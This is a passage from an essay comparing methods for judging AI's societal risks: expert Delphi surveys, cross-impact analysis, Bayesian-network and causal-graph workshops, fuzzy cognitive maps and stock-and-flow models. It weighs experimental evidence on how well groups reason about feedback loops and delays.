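A third approach asks experts to score each risk separately, without scenarios or a causal graph. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered anonymously, saw the others' ratings and reasons, and could revise their own answers over three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, those with relevant expertise divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more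 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

If governments and companies carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to the experts' average ratings. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from this that some catastrophe is very likely, because they didn't ask for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85 per cent. If all 18 described the same catastrophe, it would be 10 per cent. We can't tell from the ratings where the true chance lies between these figures.

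Some of the definitions overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", at 21.5 per cent, and "weapons and cyberattacks", at 21 per cent, both cover an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6 per cent, is less a separate harm than a cause of others, since its danger is that racing companies release unsafe systems. A graph would put it upstream, with arrows to several of the other risks. That would also help to interpret the experts' ratings when they assumed pragmatic safety measures. The figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent and the one for dangerous capabilities to 12 per cent, but the ratings don't show whether less racing between companies caused part of the second fall.

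The ratings may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that their panelists were AI risk specialists without a forecasting record, that worried experts may have been more eager to take part, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. Tetlock's experts became less consistent as they considered more possibilities in detail, and a list of 24 separate dangers may have a similar effect.

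Still, the format allowed 272 people to take part, far too many to draw one graph together. The study also covered questions that neither *AI 2027* nor the graphs so far address directly, such as who should act. The experts gave most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable.

### Combining the formats

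*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, by Koessler and Schuett, reviews ten techniques from other industries and grades how strongly AI companies should adopt them. The Delphi method is "strongly recommended", scenario analysis and causal mapping are both "recommended", and cross-impact analysis is "encouraged", the weakest of the three grades. The grades reflect Koessler and Schuett's judgement of how well each technique suits catastrophic AI risks; they didn't test the techniques against each other. They also advise against relying on any single technique, which seems right because stories and graphs make up for each other's weaknesses.

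Cross-impact analysis already combines several of these formats. Experts list events, estimate the probability of each, and estimate how much each event would change the probability of each of the others. A computer can use these estimates to find combinations of events that go together, and a writer can turn each combination into a scenario. Koessler and Schuett report that Kilian and co-authors (2023) used the technique to generate scenarios of the global AI landscape.

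The method can catch the conjunction fallacy. Suppose an expert gives a 50 per cent chance that China centralises its AI research and a 20 per cent chance that it steals the weights, then says that theft would have a 60 per cent chance if China centralised. That implies a 30 per cent chance of both, which is more than the 20 per cent she gave to theft overall, so she must revise at least one estimate. However, the method requires many questions, since eight events need 56 estimates of influence. The answers also describe which events go together, but don't necessarily explain why. In the example, the expert may link centralisation and theft only because she thinks China's lag leads to both.

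Causal maps can generate scenarios too. In *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for futures studies* (2014), Antonie Jetter and Kasper Kok recommend fuzzy cognitive maps, the graphs with a weight on each arrow, partly because they make people's hidden assumptions explicit. A team can run one map from several starting points, such as strict and loose export controls, and write a scenario around each result. The scenarios share one set of causal assumptions, so a reader who disputes an arrow knows which scenarios would have to change.

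James Derbyshire and George Wright instead ask scenario writers to think harder about causes. In a 2017 paper, they argue that the most popular way of developing scenarios concentrates on events that trigger other events. They borrow Aristotle's wider list of causes, which also includes what a thing is made of, how it is organised and what purpose it serves. A writer using this list for *AI 2027* would have to record what the Chinese leader wants AI for, which the plus sign between lag and centralisation does not show.

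## Do groups judge better with a graph?

A theoretical comparison of graphs and stories can show where each is likely to go wrong, but testing whether people reason better with a graph takes an experiment. The most careful experiments tested BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), a website on which small groups build Bayesian networks. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded it as one of four competing systems meant to improve analysts' reports.

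BARD takes a group through choosing variables, drawing arrows and adding probabilities. At each step, members can see one another's work only after publishing their own. They then discuss and revise, and a facilitator submits a written report for the group. The software calculates what the network implies and drafts some text to explain it.

### Teams against individuals

IARPA planned a large independent test of all four systems, but so many volunteers dropped out that it ended early without usable results. In a smaller trial with paid participants, BARD's developers randomly assigned 198 adults to BARD teams of six to nine, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020, *Individuals vs. BARD*). Over five weeks, the participants worked on three problems and wrote reports justifying their answers. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for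 specific observations, such as noticing that one source is more reliable than another.

| Problem | Points available | BARD teams' average | Individuals' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

The second parts contained traps that psychologists had already studied. The trap in "kernel error" is called explaining away. Suppose a strict AI law can result only from an incident or a treaty. News of the law should make both seem more likely, but news of a treaty should then make an incident seem less likely, because the treaty already accounts for the law. People often fail to make this second adjustment. The trap in "cyberattack" is dependent evidence, where a second test adds less than it seems to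 because it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first.

The teams outscored the individuals by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, depending on the problem, which is a very large lead for a study of reasoning. About half of the participants in each condition dropped out. Korb and colleagues doubt that the dropouts explain the lead, because it didn't grow as more people left. They also disguised some reports as coming from the other condition, to check whether markers favoured BARD's report format, and found no effect. Still, they were testing their own system, mostly on problems that their team had developed.

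### Was it the graph?

Besides a graph, members of the BARD teams had colleagues, longer training, a report template and software that did the arithmetic. Colleagues alone could make a large difference. If one person in five can solve a problem, a team of five has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) of including at least one person who can solve it, and then only has to recognise the right answer.

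*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people worked alone, 29 with a single-user version of BARD and 30 with blank Word documents and general advice on reasoning with probabilities. The BARD users earned 48 per cent of the available points and the others 32 per cent. On explicit questions alone, the gap was wider, at 48 to 20 per cent. The software seems to help people who work alone, but the BARD users also had up to 3.5 hours of training, compared with 1.5 hours for the others. The experiment can't separate the graph's effect from that of the extra training or the automatic calculations.

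Putting the two experiments together leaves some gaps:

| Setting | Without BARD | With BARD |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, in the laboratory | 32% | 48% |
| Alone, online | 17% | Not tested |
| In teams, online | Not tested | 41% |

BARD's advantage was 24 points in the online team experiment and 16 in the individual laboratory experiment. Korb and colleagues take the difference as tentative evidence that group work adds a benefit beyond that of the graph. However, the teams using BARD scored lower than the individuals using it, and the gap was wider online because the people without BARD did much worse there. The laboratory participants also worked under exam conditions and could win bonuses of up to £250, so comparing scores across the two experiments is weak evidence about the effect of group work.

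Neither experiment compared teams that had a graph with teams that didn't. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams with ordinary documents would have beaten the BARD teams. They are probably right about these problems, but someone organising an AI policy workshop already plans to bring people together and needs to know how much a graph would add.

It is unclear whether drawing the graph helps without the calculations. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which gets the sums right whatever numbers the user enters. A causal loop diagram does no calculations. The nearest evidence they cite is on argument mapping, in which people draw the logical structure of an argument as a tree. According to a review of that research, a course in it improved students' critical thinking by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. That is a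 useful gain, but it took a semester, and the diagrams weren't causal.

In a third experiment, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues tested what people gain from seeing each other's graphs (*Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*). Participants with a little training drew a graph for each of two problems. They then saw and rated six other graphs per problem, and could revise their own. The revised graphs were closer to the correct answer than the first attempts, and the top-rated graphs were closer still.

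This supports the common advice to draw alone first and compare afterwards. It also suggests that experts could simply choose the best whole graph instead of merging graphs arrow by arrow. If all the candidates are acyclic, the chosen graph will be too. But a specialist's one good arrow is lost if the rest of their graph is poor. The participants had an easier task than a real panel, since they chose their variables from a list and the other graphs came from a set the researchers had selected beforehand.

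All three experiments used problems with known answers. In the team experiment, the problem texts also supplied the probabilities, so participants didn't have to estimate them. The results are good evidence that people using BARD reason more reliably from given facts to the right conclusion, but they provide no evidence that a panel would draw the right arrows between AI capability and regulation or put the right numbers on them.

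### Evidence from real organisations

Field research mostly concerns group model building, in which managers or officials work with a facilitator to build a causal loop diagram or a stock-and-flow model of a problem they face. Akkermans and Vennix noted in *Clients' opinions on group model-building* that little was known about its effectiveness beyond anecdotes and consultants' statements that it works.

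In a working paper from 1999, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, in *Group Model Building*, gathered reports on 81 projects. The published version of their review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), covers 107 and criticises the wide variety in how researchers reported and assessed them. The results for the first 81 look excellent:

| Outcome | Projects reporting on it | Positive reports |
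|---|---|---|
| Insight into the problem | 71 | 67 |
| Commitment to the results | 30 | 27 |
| Better communication | 32 | 31 |
| Consensus | 40 | 37 |
| Changes in the organisation | 36 | 33 |

(The figure for consensus may be too high, because the working paper's breakdown by type of study adds up to only 27 positive reports.)

Most of these results rest on what participants and facilitators said. Sixty-seven of the 81 projects were case studies that described the outcomes in words, and another 12 gave participants a questionnaire afterwards. People who have spent days building a model with a consultant have reasons to call it worthwhile, and so does the consultant, although outsiders could at least have observed the organisational changes. Failed projects are also less likely to reach a journal. Rouwette and colleagues discuss all of these problems.

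Only two of the projects measured insight and agreement objectively. In one, on health care insurance, Verburgh tested participants before and after. Their insight increased significantly, but their views of the problem didn't become significantly more alike. In the other, Huz and colleagues used a control group, though without random assignment. Insight increased there too, and participants agreed more about the system's goals, but not significantly more about strategies for changing it. So the objective measures support the reports of insight better than the reports of consensus. Two projects are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is a good reason not to rely on what participants report at the end of a workshop.

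Vennix found in 1990 that people understood a system better after using a computer simulation of it, but a control group taught in a traditional way improved about as much. Without the control group, the improvement would have been credited to the simulation. The participants used a finished model rather than building one, so this isn't a direct test of group model building.

One project in the review failed on every outcome in the table. Rouwette and colleagues blame the unstructured discussion and the issue itself, which was politically sensitive and too broad for the group to focus on. A single failure can't show that the method is unsuitable for political questions. But "how will AI affect politics?" is also sensitive and broad, so this project resembles Cremer and Whittlestone's subject more closely than most of the successes do, many of which involved companies modelling their own business.

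More evidence has accumulated since then. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, some of them controlled experiments. They still called for studies of several cases rather than one, more work in applied settings, and objective measures to supplement the surveys. Studies with a control group can still depend on subjective measures. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile*, for example, compared participants' perceptions in 13 groups that used the method and 13 that didn't.

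Martin and colleagues cite this long record of participatory modelling as evidence of success when they recommend the method for designing fairer algorithms. The record suggests that people find the process useful and learn from it, but it offers much less evidence on whether the finished diagrams are accurate.

### Merging the maps of fishers

Fisheries allow a more direct check on accuracy, because scientists have studied them independently of the people who fish. In *Wisdom of stakeholder crowds in complex social–ecological systems* (2020), Payam Aminpour and colleagues collected causal maps from different kinds of people with a stake in a fishery. They averaged the maps and compared the results with scientific knowledge of the same system.

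The average map from a diverse crowd was comparable to the best scientific understanding, and better than the averages from more uniform groups. But a simple average over a larger sample could be less accurate than one over a smaller sample. Larger samples did better when the researchers first averaged the maps within each type of stakeholder and then averaged across the types.

In an invented example, the true weight of an arrow is 0.5. Anglers tend to put it at 0.8, because they notice one side of the problem, and managers tend to put it at 0.2. A simple average of 90 anglers and 10 managers gives 0.74, and recruiting another 100 anglers moves it further from the true weight. Averaging within each group, then weighting the two groups equally, gives 0.5 however many anglers take part. Recruiting more people then helps, because it makes each group's average more stable.

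A second paper by Aminpour and colleagues, *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems* (2021), studied striped bass in Massachusetts and again found an advantage in pooling different kinds of stakeholder. For a panel on AI, this suggests averaging the engineers' maps and the political scientists' maps separately before combining them, especially if one group is much larger. But the method works only if the groups err in different directions. If anglers and managers both overestimated the strength of an arrow, weighting the two groups equally wouldn't correct the error.

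These studies test pooling, but they don't test whether drawing a map improved anyone's judgement. Fishers also have an advantage over people forecasting the effects of AI, because they see what happens to the fish year after year, while nobody has repeatedly watched a society adapt to highly capable AI.

### Starting from a machine's list

For an experiment in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams to map the consequences of AI companion chatbots. Each team drew a Futures Wheel, a diagram with a topic at the centre and rings of consequences around it, and worked outwards by repeatedly asking what would happen next.

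The teams differed only in the report they read beforehand. For five teams, it listed risks that AI practitioners had thought of in earlier workshops. For the other six, it listed the same number of risks from a network of language models, each playing a stakeholder such as a parent or a regulator and passing its ideas to other models.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Machine's list |
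|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

All 11 teams used the same kind of diagram, so the experiment tests the list, not the diagram. It also counts ideas without showing that the extra ones were correct or important. With five teams on one side and six on the other, one unusually talkative team could noticeably shift the averages, which Zhou and colleagues report without a statistical test.

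Even so, the prepared list that a workshop starts with may affect which nodes end up in the graph as much as the participants do. Teams with the machine's list found an average of 3.5 risks involving failures or limitations of the AI system itself. Teams with the practitioners' list found none of these, though they found slightly more privacy and security risks. An organiser could give different teams different lists and keep a node if any team found it.

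### When nobody has the answers

Korb and colleagues could grade their participants' reports, and Aminpour and colleagues could compare their maps with fisheries science. A panel on AI and society has no comparable standard for judging its graph. Parts of the graph can be checked years later, as with the milestones for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but by then the harm it warned about will have either happened or been averted.

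When judgments can't be checked against known answers, people tend to treat agreement among experts as a sign of accuracy. This is reasonable if the experts have formed their views independently, but AI experts often haven't, since they read many of the same papers.

We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose each expert's estimate of a probability is typically wrong by s percentage points (its standard deviation), and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The typical error in the average of n experts is then:

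s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't. If s is 20 and the errors are independent, a panel of 25 experts has a typical error of 4 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the typical error is about 14 points with either 25 or a thousand experts. At that correlation, a panel of any size is no more accurate than two independent experts.

The same applies to votes on arrows. Suppose 15 of 20 experts draw an arrow from serious incidents to public concern, and 12 of them have the same well-known scandal in mind. Most of the vote then rests on one case, so it is less decisive than it looks. Recording the experts' reasons for each arrow would reveal this, which is an advantage over a survey that collects only numbers. Choosing experts from different fields may also lower the correlation between their judgments, though it would help less if, for example,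 a political scientist learned about AI from a report the engineers also rely on.

Discounting shared evidence correctly is hard, however. The "cyberattack" problem tested this, and the BARD teams earned only about a third of the points in the second part, although they had the software and figures they needed. An AI panel would lack those figures, since nobody knows how strongly its members' errors correlate.

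### Finding the disagreement

Supporters of joint graphs can reply that the graphs have benefits besides accuracy. A graph can show which arrow two people dispute, as with the critics of *AI 2027*, so they know what to investigate even if nobody can yet say who is right.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the group model building projects, 31 of the 32 reports on communication were positive, though most came from people involved in the projects. Only eight projects reported whether participants had developed a common language, and two reported that they hadn't. Bolger and colleagues found that people improved their graphs after seeing others', so they must have noticed some useful differences, but the problems had correct answers that could have guided their changes. People disputing how lobbying affects AI regulation may not have that guidance.

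A student course in the 1999 review suggests that the graph isn't enough by itself. The students built a model but gained no insight into one another's assumptions. Rouwette and colleagues attribute this to a reliance on documents for information and a lack of discussion.

Consensus is also a poor measure of whether a graph helps, because two people may discover exactly which arrow they dispute and still disagree as much as before, and a group can reach consensus because somebody gave in. A better test would randomly assign groups to discuss the same question with or without a graph. Afterwards, each member would privately state which causal links they accept and predict what the others will say. If the groups with a graph predicted one another's answers more accurately, the graph would have helped them locate their disagreements. Researchers could score this test without knowing the true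 effects of AI.

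## How can a graph represent feedback?

The networks that groups built in BARD were acyclic, as every Bayesian network must be. The five-factor example has two loops, both closed by the arrow from regulation back to AI capability. Keeping those loops requires a different kind of graph, and each of the five main options has a drawback.

### Why the loops don't fit

The product rule for probabilities works for an acyclic graph because we can order the nodes so that causes come before their effects, start with the nodes that have no causes, and work forwards. In a loop, every node has a cause inside the loop, so we have no node to start from.

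The earlier example, with its invented probabilities, runs from AI capability through incidents to regulation. An arrow from regulation back to capability turns this chain into a loop. If AI becomes much more capable with probability 0.4 under strict regulation and 0.7 under lax regulation, multiplying the probabilities around the loop for each of the eight possible outcomes gives products that add up to 0.94 instead of 1.

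Dividing all eight products by 0.94 makes them add up to 1, but the results no longer match the experts' estimates. For example, the probability of strict regulation after an incident becomes 0.61, although the expert gave 0.7.

### Copying the nodes for each period

One solution is to draw every node once for each period, with arrows running only from earlier periods to later ones. Regulation in one half-year affects capability in the next, which affects incidents in the half-year after that. This makes the graph acyclic, so the product rule applies again.

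A graph with a separate node for each variable at each point in time is arguably the most faithful picture of a loop. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) give the example of a product's price, which depends on supply and demand, which in turn depend on the price. They point out that the process behind such a system is acyclic over time, and that cycles appear when researchers approximate the process or describe only the state it settles into.

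Repeating every node for each half-year makes the graph larger, so five nodes over ten half-years become fifty. If each node also depends on its own previous state, as regulation surely does, a graph of yes-or-no nodes needs 24 probabilities for each step from one half-year to the next, plus five for the first half-year. The total is 29 if the experts think the relationships stay the same throughout, and 221 if they think the relationships change at every step.

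Someone also has to choose how long each arrow takes. Public concern can follow an incident within days, while a law may take years. If every arrow takes half a year, the public's balancing loop, which has four arrows, takes two years, and the industry's reinforcing loop, which has three, takes 18 months. The industry's loop is then faster only because it has one fewer node, though no expert claimed that it was faster. The organisers can fix this by drawing slow arrows across several periods, such as from concern in one half-year to regulation three half-years later. Monthly periods would allow finer delays, but five years would then require 300 nodes.

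### What plus and minus signs leave out

A causal loop diagram doesn't need probabilities or copies of nodes. It shows both loops in the five-factor example at a glance, which is often enough for a first workshop. But the signs don't show which loop is stronger, so readers can't tell from them whether a rise in AI capability leads to further increases or dies away.

Which loop is stronger can also change over time. *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) describes how a new product spreads. Recent buyers recommend it to other people, who buy it and recommend it in turn, so sales accelerate. But each sale also leaves one fewer potential buyer. Eventually few remain, and sales fall to the level needed to replace worn-out units. A causal loop diagram of this market has one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop, and it looks the same during the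 boom and the bust. In the paper's example, sales at the video game company Atari roughly doubled every year from 1976 until they passed two billion dollars, then plummeted within a year.

### Which loop is stronger?

To compare the loops we need weights. The simplest version is linear, meaning that effects are proportional to their causes and add up. A weight of 0.8 on the arrow from capability to incidents then means that one extra unit of capability leads to 0.8 extra units of incidents. Here is an invented set for the five-factor example:

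| Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|
| AI capability → incidents | 0.8 |
| Incidents → public concern | 0.5 |
| Public concern → regulation | 0.5 |
| Regulation → AI capability | −0.5 |
| AI capability → industry influence | 0.6 |
| Industry influence → regulation | −0.5 |

Multiplying the weights around a loop gives its strength:

- Balancing loop: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.10
- Reinforcing loop: 0.6 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.15

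Suppose a technical advance gives capability a lasting push of one unit. Of whatever total rise x this leads to, the balancing loop takes away 10 per cent and the reinforcing loop adds 15 per cent, a net gain of 5 per cent. So x = 1 + 0.05x, which gives x = 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05. The system slightly amplifies the push. (Adding the two strengths is enough here because both loops pass through capability.)

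Now suppose a second expert accepts every weight except the last and thinks industry influence affects regulation by only −0.2. The reinforcing loop falls to +0.06, the two loops add up to −0.04, and the result is 1/(1 + 0.04), or about 0.96, so the system now dampens the push. Whether the system amplifies or dampens the push therefore depends on the one disputed weight, with the turning point at about −0.33. Averaging the two experts' weights gives −0.35 and a result of 1.005, which would mean that the feedback hardly matters.

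This dispute may matter little for forecasting AI capability, since 1.05 and 0.96 are fairly close. It matters much more for forecasting regulation, which ends up 0.11 units looser under the first expert's weights and 0.08 units stricter under the second's.

The stronger the loops, the more an error in their strength changes the result. If the loop strengths add up to 0.90, a one-unit push grows to 10 units, and if they add up to 0.95, it grows to 20. At exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. Above 1, it gives meaningless answers, such as −5 for a sum of 1.2, even though calculating the effects round by round shows capability growing without limit.

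### Equations with no answer, or several

The linear example is a small structural causal model, a set of equations with one for each node, usually including random influences from outside the graph. If the graph is acyclic, the equations always have exactly one solution. Bongers and colleagues show that with cycles they may have none or several, and their simplest examples have only two variables. The equations x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ hold whenever the two variables are equal, so they have infinitely many solutions, while x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ have no solution.

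A policy can also turn a model that has a solution into one that has none. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example with three variables and two loops, of strengths +1 and −1. The loops cancel, and the equations have a solution. Holding one of the variables at a fixed value cuts the balancing loop and leaves a reinforcing loop of strength exactly 1, and the equations no longer have a solution.

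The five-factor example has a milder version of this. Suppose a government holds public concern constant, perhaps through a very successful reassurance campaign. This cuts the balancing loop, which passes through concern, and leaves the reinforcing loop at +0.15. With the first expert's weights, a one-unit push to capability now raises it by 1/(1 − 0.15), or about 1.18 units, compared with 1.05 before. The campaign changes this result even though it has no direct arrow to capability. Holding regulation constant would cut both loops, and the same push would raise capability by exactly 1 unit.

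Bongers and colleagues also give an example with two solutions, one positive and one negative. An analyst can't tell from the equations alone which applies, so a forecast would need information from outside the model, such as where the system started.

The 2021 paper defines a class of "simple" models that avoid these problems. Their equations have exactly one solution for every subset of the variables, whatever values the other variables take. Simple models can contain loops and still keep most of the convenient properties of acyclic ones. The five-factor example qualifies with either expert's weights, because neither loop has a strength of exactly 1, and neither does their combination. But the system may not reach its unique solution, as the −5 above shows, so an analyst has to check separately whether it will.

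### Running a fuzzy cognitive map

A fuzzy cognitive map doesn't require anyone to solve equations. The user gives each node a starting value and lets a computer update all the nodes at once, again and again. In the basic rule, which *FCMpy* (2021), a paper on software for such maps, names after Bart Kosko, the new value of node i is:

xᵢ(t + 1) = f(w₁ᵢx₁(t) + w₂ᵢx₂(t) + … + wₙᵢxₙ(t))

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight on the arrow from node j to node i, or zero if there is no arrow. We multiply the current value of each direct cause of node i by the weight on its arrow, add the results and apply the function f. A common variant also adds node i's own current value before applying f.

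The function f is a squashing function, which keeps values within a fixed range however large the sum becomes. The two usual choices are the hyperbolic tangent, which gives values from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid, f(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−λx</sup>), which gives values from 0 to 1 and is steeper when λ is larger. According to *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022), the calculation ideally stops when the outcomes that the user cares about have almost stopped changing. If that hasn't happened after a set number of steps, it stops anyway.

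The choice of squashing function affects where the map settles. With the first expert's weights and the basic rule, AI capability settles at 0 with the hyperbolic tangent, at 0.44 with a gentle sigmoid (λ = 1) and at 0.17 with a steep one (λ = 5). Part of the difference comes from scale. The hyperbolic tangent turns an input of zero into zero, while the sigmoid turns it into 0.5, so with the sigmoid a node that nothing influences ends up half "present". *FCMpy* includes a rescaled rule that treats 0.5 as neutral.

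The rest of the difference is not just scale. Suppose we hold capability at 1 instead of 0 and see how far regulation moves:

| Squashing function | Influence → regulation is −0.5 | Influence → regulation is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Gentle sigmoid | −0.015 | −0.004 |
| Steep sigmoid | −0.19 | −0.015 |

With the second expert's weight, more capable AI makes regulation stricter in the first two rows and looser in the last two. A gentle sigmoid shrinks any change that passes through a node to a quarter of its size or less. The path through incidents and public concern has one more node than the path through industry influence, so it weakens the change more. The experts said nothing that would justify this difference, and a user who tried only one function wouldn't notice it. It is safer to run the map with several functions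 and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

According to *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021), the weights and the squashing function together determine whether a map settles at a fixed point, repeats a cycle or behaves chaotically. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) states that functions with only two or three possible outputs can produce cycles but never chaos, while continuous functions such as the hyperbolic tangent can produce chaos. A cycle in the output may therefore reflect the politics being mapped or result from the choice of function.

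The opposite problem is a map that always settles in the same place. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) explains that this happens, whatever the starting values, when a map converges to a unique fixed point. The five-factor example does this with all three squashing functions, so a user who raises the starting value of incidents to model a wave of them will get the same final result as before. To get a different result, the user has to hold incidents at the higher value throughout the run or choose an update rule that keeps some influence from the starting values.

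The steps of a fuzzy cognitive map also have no fixed length, so a user can't convert them into dates. The graph that Cremer and Whittlestone drew in 2020 had none of these difficulties because it had no weights. It also had only plus arrows, since they were interested in how capabilities enable each other. A graph with only plus arrows can contain reinforcing loops but not balancing ones, so it would be a poor starting point for anyone who wants to add regulation.

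### Accumulation and delay

A stock-and-flow model has real units of time, and it separates stocks from flows, which the other graphs treat alike. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains, like water in a bath, and a flow is a rate, like the speed at which water comes from the tap. The level of a stock is its starting level plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out.

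In the five-factor example, incidents per month are a flow, while public concern is probably a stock, because people remember past incidents for a while. Suppose concern stands at 100 points and fades by 10 per cent a month, and each incident adds 5 points. In a month with four incidents, concern loses 10 points, gains 20 and ends at 110. If incidents fall to three the next month, concern still rises, because it loses 11 points but gains 15, ending at 114.

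The plus sign from incidents to concern is still correct, because a fourth incident would have brought concern to 119. But someone who sees only the plus sign could easily expect concern to fall as soon as incidents do.

Delays matter just as much, because they can make a balancing loop swing back and forth. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, explains this by comparing hammering a nail with ordering dinner. The rule for a nail is to keep hitting it until it is flush with the board, checking after each blow. This works because each blow takes effect at once. A hungry diner who followed the same rule would order a meal, still be hungry when the waiter next passed, and order another. By the time the first meal arrived, several more would be on their way.

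A legislature can do the same with rules. Suppose there are 10 more serious incidents a month than the public will tolerate, and every six months the legislature passes rules that will remove half of the current excess. If the rules work within six months, the excess falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If they take 18 months, the excess is still 10 at the next two sessions, so the legislature passes three sets of rules that will each remove 5. As these take effect, the excess falls to 5, then to zero, and then incidents drop to 5 a month below the tolerated level. The rules now look needlessly strict, so the legislature starts to repeal them. Repeal also takes 18 months to take effect, so incidents keep falling at first and later rise above the tolerated level again.

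All of this happens without any reinforcing loop or outside shock. The legislature could avoid most of it by accounting for the effect of the rules it has already passed before adding more.

Modellers have to supply the equations and data for a stock-and-flow model. For public concern alone, they need to know how fast it fades and how much one incident changes it, and they need similar numbers for every other arrow. Even a small system gets complicated. Sterman studied a beer supply chain game in which four players each make one decision a week, and its equations were too complex for him to calculate the best strategy. He knew every delay because the rules of the game fixed them, but nobody knows how long industry influence takes to loosen a country's AI rules, or whether the time is similar from one law to the next.

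In the AI governance white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) nevertheless recommends testing proposed AI rules in simulations, including ones of this type, before putting them into force. He notes that the effects of regulation often feed back late and indirectly, and he wants simulations to reveal unintended consequences, not to make predictions. That aim is more realistic because a model with guessed delays can't predict when a backlash will come, but it can show that a rule that looks stable with a six-month delay becomes unstable with an 18-month delay.

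### How badly do people judge accumulation and delay?

Experiments suggest that experts would reason poorly about the loops without a model, even if the systems were simple and the experts well trained.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus. About 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and when the most people left. But only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

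People can answer the first of these harder questions without arithmetic. The store fills up while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross. The most common mistake, made by 29 per cent, was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Someone making the same mistake would expect public concern to peak when incidents do.

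How serious this problem is may depend on how the question is asked. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* reports that most participants solved problems of this kind when the researchers put them in words. This is encouraging for workshop organisers because it suggests that experts can reason about accumulation if someone describes it plainly, though not necessarily from a graph of two lines.

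Sterman's beer game also tests delay. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next in line, which arrives weeks later. They pay to hold beer in stock and twice as much for orders they can't fill. They aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. In week five, that demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there until the game ends.

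Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included students and senior executives. Customer demand changed only once, but orders and stocks rose and fell in cycles averaging 21 weeks, and factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same limited information. When Sterman fitted such a rule to the players' decisions, he found that on average they took into account only about a third of the beer already on its way, so they kept ordering more.

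Practice might fix this, but the evidence is mixed. Fu and Gonzalez found that people got significantly better at the beer game by playing it repeatedly. Paich and Sterman had 122 students, mostly studying for an MBA, manage a simulated new product over ten years, up to five times each. They varied how strongly buyers influenced other people and how soon products needed replacing. The students' results improved on average, but they remained much worse when feedback was strong, and experience did not reduce that difference. The students seem to have learned the game's usual numbers without learning how the feedback loops worked.

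Paich and Sterman also mention a body of research, including a large German literature led by Dietrich Dörner and Joachim Funke, which finds that, with few exceptions, people make poor decisions in complex systems that change over time. In many of these experiments, people with little or no relevant training ran a simulated national economy or fought simulated forest fires, so inexperience could explain their poor decisions. Inexperience is a less plausible explanation when business students manage a product.

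These experiments suggest asking experts about one arrow at a time, including how long it takes to act, and leaving the loops to a computer. They don't show that experts choose the wrong arrows, because none of them asked anyone to draw a causal graph. A panel drawing one could also repeat a mistake from the beer game, where most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. For example, experts who see regulation tighten and loosen over the years may add a node for an outside shock to explain each turn, when a delay on an arrow they have already drawn would produce the same pattern.

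## Why are loops between AI and politics hard to represent?

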